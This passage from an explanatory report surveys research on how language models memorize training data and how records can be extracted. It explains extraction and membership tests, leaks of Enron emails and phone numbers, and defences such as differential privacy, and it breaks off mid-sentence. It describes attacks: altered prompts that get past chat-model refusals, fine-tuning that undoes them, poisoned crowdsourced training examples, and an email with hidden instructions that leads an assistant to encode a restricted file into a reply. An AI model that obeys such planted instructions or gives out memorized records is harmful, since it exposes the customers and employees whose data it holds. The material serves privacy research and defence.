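Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings. Because these strings contain no patterns, a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. The amount stored grew with the dataset, then stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Estimates vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for models that had to learn random labels.

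By any of these figures, secrets take up so little space that a company's fine-tuned model has room to store its customer list. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold about 108 million ten-digit account numbers if it held nothing else. At 0.78 bits, it could hold more than 23 million. The 65,536 added numbers in the earlier LoRA example could hold about 7,000 account numbers at the higher rate, though Morris and colleagues did not test LoRA.

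In pretraining, by contrast, the training text far exceeds what the model can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in 2,000, so it can retain little of the average passage. In their experiments on web text without duplicates, once the dataset was large enough, models completed passages from the training data almost exactly as often as passages outside it. But this average is a poor guide to whether a model memorizes an account number that appears in fifty copies of a thread.

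### The extraction test

The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens, about 75 English words, from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and generates the continuation by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted only if the next 50 tokens the model produces exactly match the rest of the passage, called the suffix.

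Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than choosing greedily, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probabilistic form of the test measures how likely one such answer is to reproduce the suffix. The tester can calculate this without sampling, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, where Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, had a probability of 0.14 of reproducing the exact suffix, or about one try in seven. Its greedy continuation differed slightly, so the standard test would have missed the passage.

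If one sample reproduces the suffix with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent samples all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$. Raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 tries, which a program can send in little time. Even a probability of 0.001 requires the model to give the 50 true tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87.

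The tester supplies the true prefix, which an outsider attacking a deployed model may not have. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats the test result as a loose upper limit on what an attacker could recover, and the amount actual attacks recover as a loose lower limit.

Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so prompting them with only a prefix understates how much they have memorized. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two of them on 10,000 Enron messages. When they supplied the text on both sides and blanked out only the sensitive details, the models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of these details as they did from a prefix. One model, LLaDA-8B, filled in 40.5% of the email addresses correctly. A scrubbed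 copy of a company's mail has the same form, so anyone who obtained one could use it to prompt a diffusion model trained on the originals for the missing details.

### Ruling out good guesses

A correct completion is evidence of memorization only if the model was unlikely to guess it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They compared Wikipedia passages from the model's training data with passages from articles that appeared after that data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only newer passage it completed turned out to contain older text. This comparison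 is especially necessary when testing for names and phone numbers, because they are short.

The same comparison can reveal memorized text that hardly anyone will ever extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely passages that counted as memorized had a probability near 10⁻²¹, just above the threshold that the researchers had based on the highest-scoring passage in a newer book by the same author. At a thousand tries a second, extracting one of them would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

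Exact matching can also be too strict, because a single changed comma counts as failure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore also counted near-verbatim extraction, where the output differs from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. This measure is sensible for prose, where five small changes leave the meaning intact, but less informative for identifiers, because five wrong tokens could be half the digits of an account number.

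### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method is to compute the model's loss on the text and infer that the text was included if the loss falls below some cut-off. Membership inference is a weaker finding than extraction because the tester must already have the text and learns only a yes or a no, whereas extraction can reveal a number the tester never had. Membership inference is also easier. In one case, Morris and colleagues scored 0.97 on membership (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but could not extract any passages.

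Correctly confirming that a person's record was in the training data can still harm that person. If a model was trained only on disciplinary files, showing that a certain person's file was among them reveals that the person was disciplined.

The loss-based method fails for most text in very large training sets. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the method does no better than guessing on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a ratio they consider normal for current models. A failed membership test is therefore poor evidence that a particular record is safe, since a rare or often repeated record is not an average text.

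### Enron emails in the Pythia models

The most direct measurement of memorized company email also comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues. They tested Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile, which includes Enron emails. They split the first 100 tokens of each of 10,000 different emails into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. As controls, they used 2,000 legitimate emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters, after removing news digests that the models could have seen elsewhere.

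| Model | Greedy, exact match | Exact match with probability of at least 0.001 | Control emails, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.74% | 1.92% | 0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.81% | 3.53% | 0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.86% | 5.16% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.84% | 6.52% | 0% |

Allowing up to five changed tokens raised the largest model's extraction rate to 7.80%, and still no control email counted as extracted. The control results make it very unlikely that the models were just good at guessing how emails continue. The greedy rate rose about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model also stored the text more precisely. For the typical extracted email, the exact wording made up 62% of the total probability of all close versions found, compared with 5% in the smallest model. This precision matters for account numbers, because an approximate copy is of little use.

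A rate of 7.80% is high for pretraining data. OLMo 2 13B, a model of similar size, reached 1.88% on Wikipedia passages by the same measure. The duplicates in the Enron collection probably explain part of the gap, although the two models' overall training data also differs.

The figures count any memorized passage, whether a legal disclaimer or a home address, so they do not measure the share of emails that leak something private. They also cover only the opening of each email, and an email counted as safe may contain a memorized passage further down.

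### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

Published extraction rates vary widely, largely because researchers choose different passages. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) used 1,000 passages from a public extraction contest. Each occurs only once in the Pile, but the organizers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract. The researchers generated 20 continuations of each prefix and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. It matched the original text exactly for 19.8% of prefixes with GPT-Neo 125M, 50.8% with GPT-Neo 1.3B and 70.6% with GPT-J 6B, all open models from EleutherAI. Pythia 6.9B reached 62.5% on these passages, although it had completed only 2.86% of the Enron openings with greedy decoding.

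The researchers wanted to learn whether membership inference could help an attacker pick the right continuation from the 20, but it barely helped. The best of the ten alternative scores they tried improved the result by at most half a percentage point for any of the eight models. The model's own probability already contained nearly all the useful information.

Their second experiment is closer to what companies do. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with LoRA on Enron emails. They mixed 2,000 emails that each contained a phone number into 14,500 ordinary ones. A thousand of the 2,000 appeared once, and four groups of 250 appeared two, three, four or five times. They then gave each model the text before the number and had it continue with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of numbers that each model completed correctly, by how often the email had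 appeared.

| Fine-tuned model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Even when a phone number had appeared only once, the models completed it at least a third of the time. With groups of 250, chance could explain Llama's small dip between three and four appearances.

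Al Sahili and colleagues do not report a matching test on numbers absent from the fine-tuning data, so part of the 33.5% and 44.8% may have other causes. Some emails may contain the number earlier in the text, for instance in a quoted signature, so the model only has to copy it. Both models' pretraining data may also have included the Enron emails. If the emails in each group were similar, neither explanation accounts for the rise from one appearance to five. Repetition during fine-tuning therefore seems responsible for about 40 percentage points with Llama and 50 with Qwen.

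An attacker would also want to know which of the numbers were right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect completion, the model gave the correct one the higher probability about 91% of the time.

### Names in hospital files

In the phone-number experiment, the models learned to predict text that included the numbers. Many companies fine-tune for a narrower task, such as training a model to produce only a recommendation from a case file. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether names in the case file can leak anyway. They trained models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. They then gave the models the text leading up to a patient's or doctor's name and the first letter of the name.

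Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly, presumably by guessing common ones. Afterwards it completed 91, but both counts covered only 15 different names. Over several training runs, the count after fine-tuning averaged about 46, with wide variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 83 to 48. Fine-tuning made the 1B model more confident about the names, but this experiment is weak evidence that it made many more people's names extractable.

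Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models output it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorized them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. These results seem to conflict with the phone-number results because the two experiments repeated different things. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated a whole email, so the same words always came before the same number. In a hospital header, the same words come before thousands of different names, so they don't indicate which name comes next. Quoted threads and signatures are more like the repeated email, while forms and invoices are more like the header.

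### From small open models to frontier models

None of the email and hospital experiments used a model with more than 12 billion parameters. The tests work best when researchers know the training data and can read the model's probabilities. Laboratories keep both largely private for the most capable ("frontier") models.

Results for books suggest that a model's size can greatly affect how much it memorizes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact suffix of 1.21% of the passages in *The Great Gatsby*, while Llama 2 70B did so for 20.91%. But for Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, the 70B model reached only 0.31%. *Gatsby* probably appears on the web in far more copies and quotations, and a larger model seems to store more of the text that recurs often in its training data, without storing everything. A single company's archive has few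 copies elsewhere, so its risk in pretraining depends mostly on how often text is repeated within the archive.

Frontier developers may also remove duplicates more thoroughly than the makers of the Pile did, and they train on far more text per parameter than Pythia's developers did. Both differences would lower the memorization rates. The Pythia table therefore doesn't show what share of Spirit's emails a Google model would memorize, and that share could be well above or well below 7.80%. The account number calculation still applies to models of any size, because a model that predicts random digits well has stored them, and larger models have more room to store them.

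The results from Al Sahili and colleagues need much less extrapolation for a company that fine-tunes a small open model on its own mail, because the company would be doing almost exactly the same thing with real customers' phone numbers.

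## How records can be drawn out of a trained model

Researchers who measure memorization usually have the true opening of each message and can read the model's probabilities. An outsider trying to extract a company's records has less information and access. How much they can extract depends mostly on whether they can chat with the model, fine-tune it, obtain a copy of its weights, or influence its training data.

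### Chat access

The standard prefix test works badly on chat models because developers train them to answer people rather than to continue a passage. Developers also train them to refuse requests for long copyrighted texts, and some screen the output before the user sees it.

Milad Nasr and colleagues got past these obstacles in 2023 with an early version of ChatGPT. They used a simple, repetitive request that was unrelated to the text they recovered and could not be aimed at a chosen document. OpenAI keeps its training data private, so the researchers counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a collection of text that the model had probably been trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

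Ahmed and colleagues wanted particular texts. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked for the exact continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to send randomly altered versions of the request until one got through. After that they supplied no more of the book and just kept asking the model to go on, often hundreds of times. Only near-exact passages of at least 100 words counted. For the first Harry Potter novel, they got these results:

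| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so these figures do not rank the models by risk. The highest figures are also far from typical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, two of them out of copyright, but most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is weak evidence about what its weights hold. As a check, the researchers tried the procedure on a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and the first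 step failed. Newer models have since come out, but in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the developers, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

One company's mail is much harder to extract than a famous book, because a private archive has none of the outside copies that help a model memorize the book. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested 81 books and found that models tended to reproduce a book more fully if it had more ratings on the website Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

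The attacker also knows how *1984* begins and can check the output against a printed copy. Someone trying to extract an airline's emails may have no opening line and no original to check against, and a model can easily invent an email that looks right. Ahmed and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 similarly invent scenes for *A Game of Thrones* that had the right characters and events, but none of this counted as extracted text.

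Former employees, suppliers and customers are better placed to extract records because they have real messages from the company and can use an old thread or a standard signature as a prefix.

Output filters are harder to apply to company records than to books. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it was about to recite, and Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of such books to check answers against. A developer could screen for a company's emails in the same way, but it would have to keep copies of them, which someone could steal.

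Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, which helps an attacker who already knows part of a record. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses, such as symptoms and a diagnosis. Their attacker has between a quarter and three-quarters of one item in a pair and wants the other item. Letting the model continue from the known text often fails, because one wrong word early on can make the rest wrong too. The researchers instead look for points where the answer could branch, follow the alternatives, and compare how the fine-tuned model and an ordinary base model behave. A continuation that only the fine-tuned model favours probably came from the fine-tuning data.

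On average, this method reconstructed the missing half 9.96% better than plain continuation and 5.73% better than an older method, a modest gain. But 13 of the 14 services the researchers surveyed returned token probabilities or planned to. A customer who remembers most of a complaint could use the same method to look for the internal reply. The experiments covered only fine-tuning that changes all of a model's weights, not LoRA.

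### Permission to fine-tune

Several developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. This fine-tuning can undo the training that keeps a chat model from reproducing what it has memorized.

Liu and colleagues cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text. They gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning and collected 100 answers to each summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 consecutive words of a book. Afterwards, the longest passage that any of the models reproduced exactly was over 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by dozens of other writers. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia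 Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories worked much less well.

The best-known figure from this work, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less secure. A word counts as recovered if any of the model's many answers contains it within a run of five words that also appears in the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words can easily match by chance. The summaries also give the model the names, events and their order, so it can rebuild a short phrase it never memorized. Cooper wanted the whole procedure repeated on books published after the models' training. He co-authored the study of commercial chat models, which accepted only passages of at least 100 words.

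The lengths of the matches support him. In the tests on other authors, 76.6% of the matched words fell in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of fifty or more. Liu and colleagues did estimate how much would match by chance, about 11%, by comparing each book with answers written about unrelated books. This estimate accounts for coincidence but not for hints in the summaries, because the summaries behind those answers described different books.

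The long passages are still evidence of memorization despite these objections. GPT-4o's answers reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least fifty words, and no summary could supply that much exact wording. Cooper himself accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized in earlier training, and cites an experiment in which Javier Rando recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles after fine-tuning ChatGPT through its public service.

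Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested the same effect on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, which are closer to company records. They used six open models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Each model learned the pairs and then trained on unrelated text. Afterward, it gave fewer of the addresses when asked. The attacker receives only this later model and has no genuine pairs to train it on.

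The attacker first has the model produce candidate addresses for a list of names, then keeps the 50 to which the model gave the highest probability, whether or not they are correct. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on those 50 with LoRA and asks for the target addresses again. Out of 100 targets, this recovered between 6 and 21 more than before the fine-tuning, depending on the model. GPT-2 Medium improved most, from 42 to 63.

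Training a model on its own guesses improves its recall, most likely because practice at matching names to addresses also strengthens the matches the model learned earlier. In one test, the practice names belonged to people outside both the memorized pairs and the targets, and none of the correct target addresses appeared among the candidates. The attack still raised GPT-2 Medium's score to about 57.

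To test whether the model was simply learning what Enron addresses look like, Li and colleagues added the same LoRA weights to a matched model that had never seen the 100 targets. That model got 13 right both before and after, so prior exposure mattered a great deal.

The attack recovered far less when the researchers replaced the real pairs with random ones, in which the answer can't be guessed from the name. It therefore threatens account numbers less than addresses built from people's names, because account numbers are closer to random. The attack also added almost nothing after unlearning, which is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Recovery went from 71.0% to 71.3% after mild unlearning and stayed at 32.0% after a stronger version. This is only partly reassuring, since the mildly unlearned model already gave out 71% of the addresses without the attack.

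### A copy of the weights

Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without asking the developer, and can run it without the developer's filters or query limits. They can also calculate the probability of any passage they suspect the model memorized, and search systematically through likely continuations instead of relying on random sampling. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier work that used such a search to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short prompt.

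An attacker who has a model's weights may not even need the start of a record to extract it. Developers teach a chat model to recognize markers that separate the user's words from its own, and these markers typically first appear in the later stages of training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, reasoned that a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn would write the kind of text that followed it in training. They collected a million such outputs from OLMo 2 13B, whose developers publish its training data, and found that many were near-copies of the 939,000 examples used for fine-tuning.

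The number of training records found in a model's output depends on what counts as a copy. Comparing the texts letter by letter found almost no copies, while comparing their meaning, using a program that places similar texts close together, found at least ten times as many. In one example, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the right answer, but the numbers in all four wrong options differed from the original. An inexact copy like this would reveal a company's refund policy or interview questions, but would be useless for recovering an account number.

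Barbero and colleagues also recovered material used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks in a training environment by trial and error. A developer therefore can't assume that tasks built from company records will stay private just because the model only practised them. The attack doesn't carry over directly to closed models, because their services normally insert the markers themselves.

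A company that fine-tunes an open model may easily lose the weights. A LoRA file is small enough to carry out on a memory stick, and anyone can download the original model it belongs to. Someone with both can also make the kind of comparison that Li, Wu and colleagues used to pick out fine-tuning data.

### Influence over the training data

An attacker can also prepare a leak before training starts. Companies often fine-tune models on conversations collected from users, so any user can add training examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attacker who uses this access to extract what other users wrote.

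The attacker contributes ordinary questions with ordinary answers. For each question, the attacker adds a second example in which someone asks for a question on that topic and the reply is the same question. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to respond to a topic with a question from its training data, including other people's questions. After the company releases the model, the attacker prompts it with about 400 topics and collects many answers for each. The attacker doesn't need token probabilities or to know which model the company started with.

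Furukawa and Oprea added 50 such examples to 5,040 genuine ones. For Qwen2.5-14B on one dataset, the share of other users' questions that came out almost word for word rose from 2.38% (about 120 questions) to 8.84% (about 445). For Llama-3.1-8B on another dataset, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The attack recovered less when the attacker could only chat with a hosted model and had to let it write the replies. It also recovered less when the company trained the model to predict only the answers, not the users' questions.

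The planted examples were hard to find because they looked like normal study questions. The best of four screening methods caught 39% of them, and most of the examples it flagged were not planted. A language model asked to judge the examples caught 4%.

These datasets contained mathematics and coding problems, which are more formulaic than office mail. Some of the increase may come from training the model to write questions, since a model that writes more questions will produce more of the common ones. Still, this route into the data exists at many companies. Anyone who can open a support ticket can add text to the ticket archive, and if the company later fine-tunes a customer-facing model on that archive, the same person can then question the model. The percentages may not carry over to tickets, however.

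### Telling a memory from a guess

Sceptics point out that a model can produce a true fact about someone without having memorized it. In the *Sleeping Secrets* experiment, the model that wasn't trained on the targets still got 13 of the 100 addresses right, presumably because many company addresses can be guessed from the person's name. Without that comparison, researchers would have attributed all 42 of the first model's correct answers to memory.

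A model may also output a passage because the prompt supplied it, rather than because the model memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. The model repeated both sets equally well, so its success was not evidence of memorization. Researchers using a subtler method search for a short, strange prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and take success as proof that the model memorized the sentence. This method worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked with a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson that the model could not have memorized, because he made it in 2026, years after the model was trained.

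Their remedy is to test every suspected record against control texts that the model can't have seen. The controls should resemble the record in source, format and length. Each text gets a score, such as the probability that the model continues it correctly. For a record *s* and *N* controls $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the test computes

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\mathrm{score}(w_i)\ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}}{N+1}.$$

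If the model had never seen the record, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so a small $\hat p$ would rarely occur by chance. With 999 controls, a record that outscores all of them gets $\hat p = 0.001$. A company that uses 0.001 as its cutoff and tests 10,000 records should expect up to ten false alarms even if the model memorized nothing.

Controls for guessing matter most for short texts. On Wikipedia passages, models completed 10-token endings far more often than 50-token ones. But when Cooper and colleagues accounted for guessing, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, they found evidence of memorization in 2.64% of passages with 50-token endings and only 1.06% with 10-token endings. A correct guess is more likely to be mistaken for memorization when the text is a name or email address than when it is an account number, which a model can hardly guess.

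Choosing controls from company mail would be awkward because even messages written after the training date quote older threads that the model may have seen. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their control for *The Hunger Games*, because it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe. They had to remove those passages before setting the threshold.

The sceptics' point is limited, because a record that fails the test may still be in the weights and come out under another prompt. A correct guess can also hurt the person it describes as much as a memorised record would. The difference between guessing and memorisation matters for the remedy, since deleting someone's record from the training data does not stop the model from guessing its contents from everyone else's records.

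### Leaks between colleagues

An employee may draw out a record just by asking a company's model a routine question. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes a company that fine-tunes a model on all its files, including pay policies that only the personnel department may read. Bob works in another department and has no access to those policies, but he can use the model. It may paraphrase the policies for him, and tests for exact text would miss this.

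A filter that looks for card numbers or medical terms isn't enough to prevent leaks, because it can't tell which file an answer came from or whether the user is allowed to read that file. Bhatt and colleagues also doubt that differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of each training record, would help enough. A plan to close an office may appear in hundreds of related documents, and hiding the influence of all of them together would make the model much less useful.

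They instead propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used to fine-tune it. The model then can't leak anything from the company's files that its users weren't already allowed to know. Choosing the documents is difficult. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 2,000 documents open to all of them. Its 300 engineers can read another 10,000, and the ten people in personnel can read another 500.

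| Model for | Permitted users | Permitted documents | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Engineers | 300 | 12,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Personnel department | 10 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

A model for everyone would learn little about engineering, but 700 people couldn't use the engineers' model. When an administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest the combination with the largest product, which here is the engineers' model. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in a large firm with thousands of overlapping permissions, so they use a shortcut. It takes each distinct list of permitted readers, finds the documents that everyone on the list may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files.

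The rule is sound, but it relies on the permissions being right. If someone has accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole firm, the rule allows training on it. Permissions also change, so when an engineer moves to sales, the company has to withdraw the engineer's access to the model as well as the files. Applied to a general model for the public, the rule would forbid training on any private archive, because the public isn't allowed to read it. A developer that buys company records therefore relies on de-identification and on limiting memorization.

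### Identifying the source of a leak

The Enron experiments are documented cases in which researchers extracted a real company's email from trained models. The email had already been public for years. The experiments show that such leaks are possible, but not how often a private archive leaks once a model is in use.

Other failures can look the same to the person reading the answer. In an ordinary breach, someone copies the files from a mailbox, a contractor or a broker, and no model needs to be involved. In a retrieval error, a search program puts a restricted file into the model's input, and the model repeats it. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to an email in which Bob has hidden instructions. The assistant fetches a file that Alice may read but Bob may not, then encodes part of it in an innocent-looking reply. Alice can review the draft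 and still send it. The proposed safeguard is to fetch only material that everyone in the exchange may read.

An investigator can separate these causes by first checking the system's logs, which should show whether the restricted text was in the model's input. If it was, the leak came from the search program or from someone who pasted the text in. If it wasn't, the investigator can disconnect the search program and repeat the question, then ask the same question of a version of the model trained without the records. The model's weights are the likely source only if the text was in the training data, the trained model produces it repeatedly, and the comparison model does not. The repair depends on the cause, since deleting a file from the searchable store fixes only a retrieval error.

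Leaks from a model's weights are easy to miss. If an answer includes a supplier's real discount, the stranger who receives it can't tell that it is real, and the supplier, which could confirm it, will probably never see the conversation.

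## Limiting memorization in training, and deleting records afterwards

A leak from a model's weights may never be discovered, so developers do better to keep records out of the weights than to wait for complaints. The easiest precautions are changes to the data before training.

### Removing duplicates and secrets

A program can remove exact duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each message and keeping one message per fingerprint. To catch near-duplicates, such as a forwarded copy with a new first line, it fingerprints many overlapping fragments of each message and treats two messages as copies if they share enough fingerprints. Stripping quoted replies and signatures first helps in a mail archive.

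Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition in the training data affects memorization. They used LoRA to fine-tune four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples mixed with email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared up to 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text that came just before the address or number. In one test, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, on the same 50 details at five levels of repetition.

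| Copies in the training data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of details the model gave out | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

For this model, cutting ten copies to one would remove nearly all of the leakage. But the number of copies that leads to heavy leakage varies considerably between models. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64.4% of the details that appeared ten times, while Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none of those but 61.7% of the details that appeared fifty times.

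The result for single copies is more reassuring than Al Sahili and colleagues' finding that their models completed at least a third of the Enron phone numbers after one appearance. The difference makes it more likely that some of those numbers came from quoted signatures or from pretraining, although the two teams also trained their models differently.

Removing duplicate messages doesn't remove repeated facts. If sales staff mention a supplier's secret discount in 300 separately written emails, deduplication leaves all 300 in the training data. Filtering doesn't help much either, because scanners, like those used in de-identification, rely on recognizable formats, and a discount of 11.5% looks like any other percentage.

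Another precaution, proposed by Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues in 2024, is to leave a fraction of the tokens, say one in four, out of the loss calculation so that the model is never trained to predict them. The model would then not learn two or three digits of a ten-digit account number, and an attacker would have to guess among 100 to 1,000 possibilities. The preceding words determine which tokens the program skips, so it skips the same digits in every copy of a passage. If the account number appears in 300 differently worded emails, however, the program skips different digits each time, and the model is eventually trained to predict all of them.

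### Training with differential privacy

Unlike these precautions, differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data can change the trained model. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which repeats four steps.

1. The program draws a random batch of *B* examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each one. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would lower the loss on that example fastest.
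2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*: $\hat g_i = g_i/\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)$. With *C* = 1, it shrinks a gradient of length 8 to an eighth of its size and leaves one of length 0.5 alone. A strange email full of random digits, which would otherwise pull hard on the weights, now pulls no harder than any other.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, divides by *B*, and updates the weights with the result. The noise hides whether any one example was in the batch.
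4. It records how much privacy the step used up. Every step reveals a little, and an accounting formula turns the number of steps, the batch size and the noise level into a total for the whole run.

That total consists of two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one example. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

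$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Under differential privacy, adding one example to the training data can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Google trained VaultGemma from scratch this way with ε = 2, which limits the multiplier to about 7.4.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, turn the definition into a limit on extraction. Let κ be the best chance of guessing the secret from everything else an attacker knows, including the rest of the training data. The chance of extracting it is then at most

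$$\delta+e^{\varepsilon}\kappa .$$

Leaving δ aside, the limit works out as follows for different secrets.

| Secret | Chance of guessing it anyway | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit account number, one guess | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Ten-digit account number, 1,000 guesses | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| Four-digit PIN, one guess | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,350 | 30% |
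| Which of ten suppliers won a contract | 10% | 74% | No useful limit |

Even a loose ε protects a random number very well, but a strict ε does little to protect a fact with only a few plausible values. The allowance δ also limits the protection. Noor and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵, so their guarantee can never put the chance of a leak below 1 in 100,000.

### A secret in 300 emails

The definition covers one example, and the developer chooses what counts as an example. VaultGemma uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on that fact. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it, which is desirable for the capital of France but not for the supplier's discount.

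A standard result called group privacy gives the protection for *k* examples together. If each has an (ε, δ) guarantee, the group has

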